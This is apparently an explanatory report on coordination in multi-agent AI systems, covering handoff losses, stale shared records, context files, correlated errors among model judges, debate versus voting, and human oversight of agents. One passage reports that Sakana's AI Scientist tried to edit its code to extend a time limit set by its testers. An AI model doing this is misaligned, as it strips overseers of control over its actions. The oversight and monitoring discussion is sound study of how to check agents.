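| Form | Quality, commercial | Efficiency, commercial | Quality, open | Efficiency, open |
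|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 92.0 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 41.0 |
| Pipeline | 89.0 | 39.9 | 76.2 | 29.1 |
| Blackboard | 94.1 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive | 92.6 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 |

In both groups of real runs, the single agent was the most efficient, whereas in the simulation the adaptive form had beaten it by 89 percent. Liu explains that coordination adds little when a strong model can already do a small task alone. With the commercial models, the single agent succeeded in every run, so the other forms could not improve on its success rate. The blackboard form also succeeded every time and had slightly higher quality, so its lower efficiency comes entirely from its higher cost.

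The open models produced better work with all three multi-agent forms, which suggests that extra steps may help weaker models more. The evidence is weak, however, because a single agent succeeded in four of eight runs and each multi-agent form succeeded in five.

### Would stronger models or longer context windows solve the problem?

Much of the evidence so far comes from small or older models, so handoff losses may shrink as models improve. A longer context window could also let one agent hold all the information, making handoffs unnecessary. The hidden-profile results partly support this, since a model with all the facts usually did far better than a group that had to share them.

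The receiving agent can also make better use of a handoff if it is allowed to reason for longer. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete manual of 1,024 entries in a compact code and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When its reasoning limit was raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly.

Models can get much better at using facts without getting much better at sharing them. Babu and colleagues tested seven sizes of the Qwen3 model. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 35.9 to 86.2 percent when one model had all the facts, but only from 18.5 to 29.2 percent when groups shared them through ordinary discussion. The gap therefore grew from 17.4 to 57.0 percentage points.

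Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, found that agents can lose much more information than their answer scores show. They divided reliable information about patients and disasters among several agents. The agents' answers were 7 to 12 percent less accurate than those of a system that had all the information, but their reconstruction of the full set of facts was about 34 percent worse. In the main tests, which also included false information, larger models often gave better answers without a matching improvement in the facts they retained. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5 answered 86.2 percent correctly but scored 33.2 percent on reconstructing the facts.

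A model may fail to use information even when all of it is in one context window. On a group travel-planning benchmark that Babu and colleagues generated, models with all the evidence scored 36.6 percent on average, while groups that had to share it through ordinary discussion scored 49.8 percent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models with all the evidence, because they voted without discussion and so had less opportunity to reason about it.

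These experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may share information more readily. But no reader, however capable, can tell whether two connectors match from two messages that both give the figure 50 percent. A longer context window helps only if the scaffold puts the right material into it. The agent that wrote the crash brief had room for the whole report, but the scaffold gave it the notes instead. For a one-page brief, the council could probably avoid the problem by having one agent both read the report and write the brief. It would still need handoffs if the sources were too long for one context window, or if some agents had access to records that the others weren't allowed to see.

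## Shared records whose meaning changes in human–AI teams

A handoff can lose information, but even a complete record can mislead its reader if the work has changed since it was written. A cockpit crew resets the speed bugs for every landing, whereas agent systems often have no similar routine for updating a plan, specification or memory file, and agents may keep using it for months.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives a small example. A coding agent working on a shop's software reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. The threshold in the file then drops to 50, but the agent doesn't see the change. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no. Rereading the file would fix this, but it wouldn't help if the team had changed its mind and nobody had edited the file.

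Lindley, Burlin and colleagues examine this harder problem in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper from November 2026. They use the term *coordination continuity* for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for joint action as the work changes. They borrow from distributed cognition, citing Hutchins on how work spreads across people and artefacts, but don't apply its full method. Most of their ideas come from computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people work together through shared technology.

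### Why access to a file is not enough

*Common ground* is what people in a conversation know and can assume the others know too. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build it as they talk. If an officer says "we're going with the smaller scheme", a colleague might ask whether that includes the road by the school, and the officer can clear up the confusion immediately. Someone who reads the same words in a file may misunderstand them without the writer finding out.

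*Articulation work* is the effort of fitting separate tasks together. In 1992, Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon made it central to the study of cooperative work. When a council postpones a vote, for example, someone has to realise that the order for road signs should wait, and tell the person placing it. A shared calendar can hold the new date, but a person or agent still has to work out whom the change affects.

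Agents could do some of this by asking questions, but they may not ask unless told to. Shaikh and colleagues (2024), whom Lindley and colleagues cite, found that language models produced fewer clarifications and acknowledgements than people did in the same kinds of dialogue. Those models are now old, and developers can instruct agents to ask.

### The framework

Lindley and colleagues distinguish the records a team keeps from the status of those records. *Durable representations* are goals, plans and role descriptions that outlast a conversation. *Coordination properties* describe how someone should treat a representation now, such as whether a goal is still current. *Interaction mechanisms* are the ways people and agents find out or change that status, such as asking a question, checking evidence or recording the reason for a decision.

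The main example is a meeting where the team wanted to show its technology to an engineering group. The team wrote the meeting's purpose in a goal file, used an agent to turn the file into a specification, and had a presentation agent work from both.

| Representation | What it held | How its status could change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The purpose of the meeting | Current during preparation, historical soon after the meeting |
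| Plan | An outline and timeline | Upheld if the presentation still follows it, superseded if the team revised only the presentation |
| Role | Instructions for the presentation agent | Fit for this meeting, in need of revision once its sources change |

A record's status can also differ between readers. One person may consider a piece of evidence verified while another wants a further check, so a single label on the file could hide an important disagreement.

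The errors this framework describes are hard to find by tracing how information was passed along. In the crash brief, an analyst could locate the step where the column heading disappeared. But when a goal becomes outdated, every copy may still match the original, so the analyst has to compare the goal with what the team now wants.

The framework also includes a four-stage cycle. People and agents *build* enough shared understanding for the next step, then *act* on it. Their actions and outside events change the situation, so their interpretations *drift* apart. They then *rebuild* a basis for continuing, without needing to agree about everything. Drift can be productive, as when two specialists develop different ideas, but it causes trouble when the participants' next actions are incompatible.

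Rebuilding takes time, so Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating it at *consequential moments*, when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others.

### Three teams

The framework draws on three settings. The first is a small scientific team that worked with large biological datasets. Lindley and colleagues followed four of its members from March to June 2026 through two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions and selected chat transcripts. The team kept notes, specifications and data definitions in a repository called Common Context. Members often gathered around one agent session and decided together what to ask, but the agent received only part of their discussion. Colleagues who later took over the code or analysis often learned what the team had done but not why.

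The scientists' best repair was a *question loop*, in which an agent asked them structured questions one at a time before starting the work. Three people gave three different answers to one question. The loop exposed such disagreements before they could affect the analysis, and the members debated them and settled on an answer.

The next setting was a machine learning research team, studied from February to June 2026. Seven researchers and managers took part in a workshop and individual interviews, and the team later completed a survey. The team set quarterly objectives, planned work in two-week periods and held weekly meetings for smaller groups. Between meetings, members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective but had different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. Agents reportedly made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person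 could follow. The team resolved these differences mainly in meetings, and people who missed one had to reconstruct the reasoning from conversation.

The third setting was the Assembly, the repository where Lindley and colleagues did their own work from March to October 2026. Their agents consulted goals and specifications first, but these files often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed. Some of the newer thinking was in the repository's 186 meeting transcripts, where it was hard to find, and some was in conversations with agents, which the wider repository did not include. For documents that people and agents wrote together, the team had agents mark their additions and link them to entries in a ledger. This made it clear who had written what, but it did not fix the outdated goals.

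Lindley and colleagues describe the cases as "illustrative and generative rather than confirmatory", and they have not tested the framework on new work. AI tools helped analyse the data from both team studies, and in the third setting the researchers studied themselves. The paper explains how goals became outdated, but does not measure how often agents acted on an outdated goal or how much harm resulted. The cases therefore support the claim that drift happens in teams that work hard to share information, but not the claim that the framework would reduce it.

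### Do context files help coding agents?

Researchers can measure what a shared record adds by studying software projects. Many projects include a *context file*, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes the project and gives instructions to coding agents. The agent's scaffold typically loads this file at the start of each session.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents attempted 300 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular projects without context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written a context file. Each agent worked both without a context file and with one it had generated. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all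 the tests.

| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Probability of a difference this large by chance | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 87% | +20% |
| Generated by the agent | New tasks | −2% | 37% | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 21% | Up to +19% |

None of these changes in success rate is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did take the files into account, using the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

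Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, checked the result with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without one and 56.9 percent with one. The experiment had only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Khatri's reading of the near misses suggests that the differences were small partly because the agents already had the project facts they needed and mostly failed at designing or writing the code.

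Lindley and colleagues cite the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues as a sign that supplying context is not enough for coordinated work. The evidence is indirect, because each agent worked alone on a well-specified task. The experiment also doesn't show how outdated files affect agents. The agents generated their files from the current code, and the developers' files came from the same version of the project as the code, though developers may not have kept them up to date.

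The finding that agents follow the instructions matters more for drift, because they may follow an outdated instruction just as readily. In one of Khatri's projects, the context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, which saved time. If the developers later sped up the tests, the same warning could discourage the agent from running useful checks.

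Outdated context files are fairly common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises work by Treude and Baltes, who found references to outdated parts of the code in 23.0 percent of 356 projects. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large project, reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

### An agent that treated every file as current

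People in an office often know without any label which documents still matter. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an agent that lacked this knowledge joined teams at a large technology company. More than 20 teams used the agent, called Team Agent, over five months. It could read shared chats and documents, answer questions, file bug reports and act without being asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

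Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled, and often flagged differences between successive versions of a document as contradictions. One participant described developers arriving in the morning to notifications about many such comments, which took them away from their planned work. The agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that another participant said nobody ever opened.

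It searched more material than people had time to read, which caused trouble but could also be useful. In one case it found a design document that a participant had posted a month earlier, since lost among other messages. The team's technical lead then approved the document.

The agent's memory was another shared record whose status was unclear. A participant who told the agent to respond less often got the answer "Sure", but didn't know where, or whether, it had stored the instruction. Another noticed that colleagues stopped answering requests for help in the chat once the agent had replied, because they took its reply as a sign that someone was dealing with the problem, even when the reply didn't help.

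Qadri and colleagues draw on research into cooperative work rather than distributed cognition. They deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, but a separate group of researchers at the company recruited the participants and analysed the interviews.

### Three readers of one outdated decision

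Suppose the town council decides in March to lower the speed limit on two streets. An officer saves a decision record that names the streets and gives the council's reason, that it can't afford more signs. In May, the council wins a grant for signs and extends the lower limit to the whole town centre. The May minutes describe the new plan but don't mention the March record, which nobody updates.

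In September, one agent uses the record to draft a letter to residents, and another uses it to prepare an order for signs. A newly hired officer checks the letter and the order against the record. All three agree, but the letter will go to too few people and the order will be too small.

| Who might notice | Possible sign | What could prevent them from noticing |
|---|---|---|
| The letter agent | The record is six months old | Many decisions that old still hold |
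| The sign agent | The budget contains a grant for signs, which conflicts with the reason in the record | The agent may not have the budget or compare it with the reason |
| The new officer | A colleague remembers the May meeting | The officer has no obvious reason to ask |
| A colleague who attended in May | The letter lists only two streets | The colleague may not see the letter before it goes out |

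The sign agent has the most useful clue only because someone wrote down why the council chose two streets. If the record had listed only the streets, the grant would not have conflicted with it. This is a good argument for the proposal by Lindley and colleagues that teams preserve the reasoning behind important decisions. The agent would also need a way to raise the conflict, such as sending the officer a question before completing the order.

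The new officer is less able to catch an error than the bridge crew's plotter, who had usually done the job of taking bearings. The officer wasn't there in May and sees two drafts that match the record. The drafts' agreement adds no evidence that the record is current, because both agents relied on it.

If the council had changed its plan in an unrecorded conversation, with no grant or minutes, the record's age would be the only clue available to either agent. Only people who had been there, or had heard from someone who was, could know about the change. The council might not be able to return the signs, so the officer could still reasonably ask whether the plan had changed before approving the order.

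### Would better retrieval, versioning or expiry dates be enough?

Better file management would catch some outdated records. The system could retrieve the newest information, track versions and make old records expire, but each measure depends on something the council's system might lack.

An agent can retrieve the May minutes only if they are among the files it can search, and even then it may not use them correctly. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that if two conflicted, the higher-numbered one replaced the other. Given the newest fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. It answered only 33 correctly when the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 to 65. The newest facts were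 often false in the real world, such as a wrong author for a famous play, so the models may have preferred the old version because it matched their training. An ordinary change of plan might mislead them less.

The May minutes pose another difficulty because they don't mention the decision they replace. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 conflicts of this kind, built from conversations with a personal assistant. For instance, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2 percent of the test questions correctly. On the simpler conflicts, where the old and new remarks concerned the same fact, it scored 92 percent when asked directly whether the old information still held, but 30 percent when the question took that information for granted. A request to "draft the letter to residents of the two streets" would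 likewise take the old decision for granted.

Special memory software did not reliably help. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the memory system Zep scored 6.0 percent even though it tracks time, while the model alone scored 8.7 percent. Chao and colleagues' prototype raised the score to 68.0 percent by checking which old memories each new piece of information affected and marking them as active, outdated or unresolved. This is good evidence that an engineering change can help, but the prototype handled only 32 to 43 percent of everyday requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the change, so marking a memory's status didn't ensure that the model acted on it.

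Versioning shows readers what changed when someone edits a record, but it does not alert them when the plan changes and the text stays the same. This happened in the Assembly, where the repository was under version control throughout. Keeping only the latest version can also hide a disagreement. *MoM* (2026) tested cases where two reports gave different locations for the same object and nothing showed which was right. A store that kept only the last report returned one confident answer, which was correct only by chance. A system that kept both reports until later evidence showed which was right then answered correctly 97.9 percent of the time.

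Old versions may also be worth keeping because, as *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated memory can remain valid as history. For example, the March record is still the right source for someone who wants to know why the council first chose two streets.

Expiry dates are useful because they prompt a review even if nobody has noticed a change. If the March record had expired after 90 days, someone would have had to review it in June, soon after the new decision. But the review would have helped only if the reviewer had looked at the May minutes or asked someone who had attended the meeting. A reviewer who read only the record might have found it clear and renewed it, giving an outdated decision a more recent date.

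With shorter expiry periods, reviewers catch changes sooner but have more work. If a change is equally likely on any day and reviewers always catch it, a record reviewed every 90 days stays outdated for an average of 45 days after a change. A council with 200 such records would need about 800 reviews a year. Halving the period would cut the average delay to about 22 days but double the number of reviews, which might make reviewers less careful.

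A better version of this reply ties reviews to events. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, a trigger for review and a condition for deleting it. The project described in *Codified Context* has a program that warns the agent when code changes but the document describing it does not. The council could similarly require a review of the March record whenever it receives a new grant for road signs. This would probably have prevented the mistake if someone had seen in March that the decision depended on money for signs.

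These measures provide some of the support that Lindley and colleagues want from systems, since an owner gives an agent someone to ask and a trigger can prompt a team to rebuild its understanding. People still have to decide how a change affects the records that depend on it, and tell the system about changes made in conversation. Lindley and colleagues have not compared their proposals with a well-kept repository that already has owners, reasons and triggers, so it is unclear how much their framework would add for a team that has one.

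## When several checkers fail together

In the council example, the officer compared two drafts with one outdated record, and all three matched. More checkers would not have helped if they had all relied on that record too. On a ship's bridge, though, extra crew members catch many mistakes, and Hutchins's work helps explain when they do.

### Overlapping knowledge on the bridge

Hutchins uses *redundancy* to mean that crew members have overlapping knowledge and can observe one another's work, so they catch errors that nobody assigned them to catch. He argued in a 1990 chapter, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, that this makes the team "very robust in the face of individual component failure".

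Seifert and Hutchins describe a ship that was directly west of a harbour at noon when someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked a point four of those lengths from the harbour. If the ship was, say, an hour out at noon, it would have reached the mark at 1500 and the harbour at 1900, three hours late. A more experienced quartermaster who happened to be watching saw the mark and objected.

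The quartermaster could do this because he knew the task at least as well as the novice. But a watcher who shared the novice's misunderstanding would have approved the mark. Redundant checkers therefore need some differences as well as shared knowledge. They are more useful if they have different evidence or different training, and if they can see the work in progress. On the bridge, the third bearing is separate evidence, the plotter has more experience than the bearing takers, and people overhear each other. However, Seifert and Hutchins note that a wider horizon of observation brings more distraction, and that overlapping knowledge means training several people in the same things.

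The reviewer in the crash brief, which saw only the draft and the notes, had few of these advantages.

### How a group can settle on the wrong reading

Letting checkers talk to each other seems an obvious way to use them better. Hutchins tested this idea in *Cognition in the Wild* with a computer simulation of groups interpreting a situation. In 2020, a blog reposted the relevant passages as *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction*, *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* and *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*.

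Each member of the group is a small network. Its units stand for hypotheses, such as "that ship is coming towards us" and "that ship is moving away". Links between units make compatible hypotheses strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other. Outside evidence raises or lowers the activation of some units, and the network then settles on a set of hypotheses that fit together and fit the evidence reasonably well. Members can differ in their links, in the evidence they receive and in how active each hypothesis is at the start.

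Further links connect the networks to one another. In *A Framework for Modeling Representational Change in Scientific Communities* (Duncan and Tweney, 1999), the pattern of these links represents who talks to whom, and their strength represents how persuasive the members are.

Even a single network shows *confirmation bias*, a tendency to discount evidence against the reading it already favours. When Hutchins increased the networks' persuasiveness, they moved faster and in groups towards one of the available readings, then responded little to further evidence. Smart, Sycara and Richardson report in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition* that when the networks communicated from the outset, the group usually showed more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did. Each network was pushed towards agreement with the others before the outside evidence had much effect.

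A simpler, invented example shows how a group can be more stubborn than its members. Five people favour reading A, and each then sees evidence for reading B. The evidence counts as +1 and each person's existing commitment to A as −0.5. Alone, each person has a positive total, +0.5, and so switches to B. In the group, each person is also influenced towards A by the other four. If each of those influences counts as −0.1, the total is +0.1 and everyone still switches. If each counts as −0.2, the total is −0.3 and nobody switches, even though the evidence would have changed each person's mind alone.

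Keeping members apart wastes their wider search if one network decides for the whole group without input from the others. Hutchins cites a ship collision in which someone in the group had the right interpretation, but it never reached the person in charge. He also simulated an arrangement in which the deciding network receives input from all the others, but they do not communicate with each other. Its interpretation then reflects the balance of opinion in the group. An agent system could do something similar by having reviewers work separately and send their reports to an orchestrator.

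The simulation shows that heavy communication can harm a group, but not how often it does. Duncan and Tweney call the models "relatively abstract", and the statistician Cosma Shalizi says in his review, *Naval Collective Intelligence*, that they do nothing for the book's argument. Other models give mixed results. In the simulations in Gavetti and Warglien's *A Model of Collective Interpretation* (2015), paying more attention to others improved a group's accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. Groups facing something new benefited from more attention to one another, while groups facing an ambiguous situation were more easily misled. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the advantage of fewer connections in another family of models depended on the parameter values chosen.

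### Three checkers and one shared cause

Checkers can fail together without communicating. If each of three checkers misses 20 percent of errors, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from one shared cause, such as a gap in training that keeps all three from detecting a certain kind of error. Each checker still misses 20 percent of errors, but the shared cause now lets 10 percent past all three. Of the other 90 percent, each checker independently misses one in nine, so all three miss about 0.1 percent of the original total. Altogether, about 10 percent of errors go undetected, more than twelve times the earlier figure.

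| Checkers | Errors that all of them miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 200 |
| Three, independent | 8 |
| Three, with half of each one's misses shared | 101 |
| Ten, with half of each one's misses shared | 100 |
| Two that share a cause, and one independent | 22 |
| Two that share a cause, and an independent one that misses 40 percent | 44 |

Adding seven more checkers of the same kind catches only one more error in a thousand. Replacing one of the three with an independent checker catches 79 more, and even an independent checker that is half as careful catches 57 more. Canhui Liu made a similar point with a simulation of agents whose errors overlap. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real models make the same mistakes.

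### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with results for 71 models, this happened about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would produce. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a reviewer that tends to choose the same wrong answers as the model it reviews is a poor check on that model.

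Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

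They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge model marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer, so it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Later studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If a panel has *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the usual formula is

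effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of *k* judges counts as *k* independent judges when *r* is 0 and as a single judge when *r* is 1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

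Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten judges, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until the researchers accounted for shared errors.

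The cause of these shared errors is less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, share errors. Its suggested explanations include shared training, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers. If the last explanation is right, some shared errors are partly a problem with the answer key.

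Other evidence suggests that some checkers could catch some of each other's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But low overlap doesn't prove that the judges' errors are independent. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a share of the errors either made, two unrelated judges that are each wrong on 30 percent of items would overlap by about 18 percent.

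### Debate compared with voting

A developer can have agents argue about work instead of checking it separately. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, each agent sees all the answers from the previous round and may revise its own. After the last round, the most common answer becomes the final one.

A debate among three agents over three rounds uses nine model calls, so it should have to beat a vote among nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Debate did better than a single answer, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote on any of the four tasks. Among ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent with one round to 87.2 percent with two, then stayed flat through five.

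*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi and colleagues, offers a theoretical reason. In their model, agents treat each other's answers as evidence and update their beliefs. The agents' average accuracy is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value in the next round equals its value now. A particular debate may raise or lower accuracy, but debate does not improve it on average.

Discussion between agents can remove the independence that makes a vote useful. Suppose nine agents choose between two answers, and each is right 60 percent of the time. If they are independent, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. If discussion makes them all adopt one agent's answer, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, even though the agents' average accuracy hasn't changed. This is an extreme case, and in the experiments with small models, debates corrected more answers than they made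 wrong.

Some experiments do favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state outright, using ten model calls for each method. Two agents debating over five rounds scored 87.91 percent, compared with 86.69 percent for a vote and 85.68 percent for single answers. The gain over voting was larger for home products, at 2.6 points. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight average advantage for debate on reasoning problems, though many gains and losses cancelled out. With equal compute, debate is sometimes a little better than voting, so a developer would need to test it on their own task.

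These experiments mostly give every agent the same question and information, so they provide little evidence about the hidden-profile tasks described earlier, where agents have to communicate because each holds a different fact.

### When a second reviewer helps

Checkers that differ from one another may work better together than identical ones. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models.

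Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on reviews of 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently generated by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 56.7 percent, a statistically significant improvement.

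The improvement may not come entirely from using different models. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so a more capable reviewer might explain part of the improvement. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work. Song is the only author, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

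A reviewer's general score can mislead for the same reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a reviewer accepts the errors that a particular worker makes. The probability that a wrong result gets through is the probability that the worker is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the reviewer accepts the error. If a worker is wrong on 10 percent of tasks and the reviewer misses 20 percent of errors in general, 2 percent of results should be wrong and accepted. But if the reviewer misses half of this particular worker's errors, the figure is 5 percent.

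Giving a checker different evidence can help even if the model stays the same. In the study of automated research systems described earlier, a language model judged flaws much more accurately when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result for Agent-as-a-Judge, a reviewer that inspects intermediate files. On 55 software development tasks, it did better than a model judge without that ability and was as reliable as the human evaluation baseline.

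Software tests provide a different kind of evidence, because running the code can reveal a failure that no model predicted. But tests check only what someone thought to test, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

Using different models may not be enough if they are all given the same evidence. Even three reviewers from three companies could not have learned the missing column heading from the crash brief's notes.

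## Where people can see and correct the work

A person can correct an error only if some sign of it falls within their horizon of observation, in a form they can read, while there is still time to act. The council officer could have refused to approve the crash brief, and the trace still contained the missing column heading, but the trace was too long to read before approving one page. Anyone who opened it a week later would have found the error only after the council had used the brief.

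### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh, whose fieldwork supplied the fruit fly cases, list four conditions for effective oversight. *Knowledge* means adequately understanding what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing enough of the agent's work, including intermediate steps, and being able to interpret it. *Control* means being able to direct the work, for example by limiting which files the agent may open. *Intervention* means pausing, redirecting or undoing the work before an error spreads.

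Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. These features let users intervene but don't help them judge whether an action is good.

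Users can also have less control than they seem to if an agent can rewrite the limits they set. In 2024, Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system for automating research, and the team that tested it set a time limit on experiments. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

These conditions have much in common with Seifert and Hutchins's list of what a person needs to notice an error. Passi and Singh add the power to act on the error, but they don't separately list spare attention, which Seifert and Hutchins include and which overseers of agents often lack.

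If an overseer lacks these conditions, an approval step may do little more than determine who gets blamed. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for overseers in this position, who absorb responsibility for failures that others did more to cause. They recommend that organisations specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a new run, and give those people time to do it. They have not tested whether systems that meet all four conditions let fewer errors through.

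### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices. One of them, *steering*, happens before a run, when people set limits, supply context and agree on a plan. It can prevent only errors that people anticipate. If they give too little guidance, the agent has to guess, and if they spell out every detail, they lose much of the benefit of delegating.

*Real-time monitoring* happens during the run, when an error may still be easy to correct. But the overseer has to interpret the agent's work as fast as it arrives, while the plan and the contents of the context window keep changing.

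*Post-hoc auditing* happens after the work is done, when the outcome is known and nobody has to keep up with the agent. It may come too late to prevent harm, and the record may be too long to read. Passi and Singh take an example from Epperson and colleagues' 2025 study of Magentic-One, the five-agent system mentioned earlier. When the researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer.

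At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, the log would take half an hour to read. Someone with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer faster, but some answers are hard to check independently. An organisation that ran 50 tasks a day with logs this long would need about 25 hours of reading to audit them all. Even then, the messages might not explain why an agent chose a certain tool or changed its plan, and other evidence may be scattered across plans, tool calls and memory.

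### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used coding agents at work. The interviews provide evidence about what overseers look at, although the study does not use distributed cognition. They found four forms of oversight, two of which correspond to steering.

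| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed forbidden actions and wrote standing instructions | Agents sometimes departed from instructions, and some developers used agents that another team had set up |
| Planning with the agent | Revised a plan together, split the task into small parts and sometimes wrote the key piece of code | Developers couldn't always tell how much detail the agent needed |
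| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at logs and watched for unusually long runs | An agent that had gone wrong often stayed off course after a correction, so some developers stopped it and started again |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, ran tests and asked for fixes | Unfamiliar code took longer to understand, and each fix could require another full review |

Planning with the agent has an advantage over the other forms because a plan is short, readable and available before anything goes wrong. One developer preferred to agree on a design first because changing it was easier than changing the code later. But a plan can't show what the agent will do when it meets something unexpected.

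The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents during a run. The researchers suggest this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. People who delegate longer tasks may need to monitor agents more, and agents have become capable of much longer tasks since the interviews.

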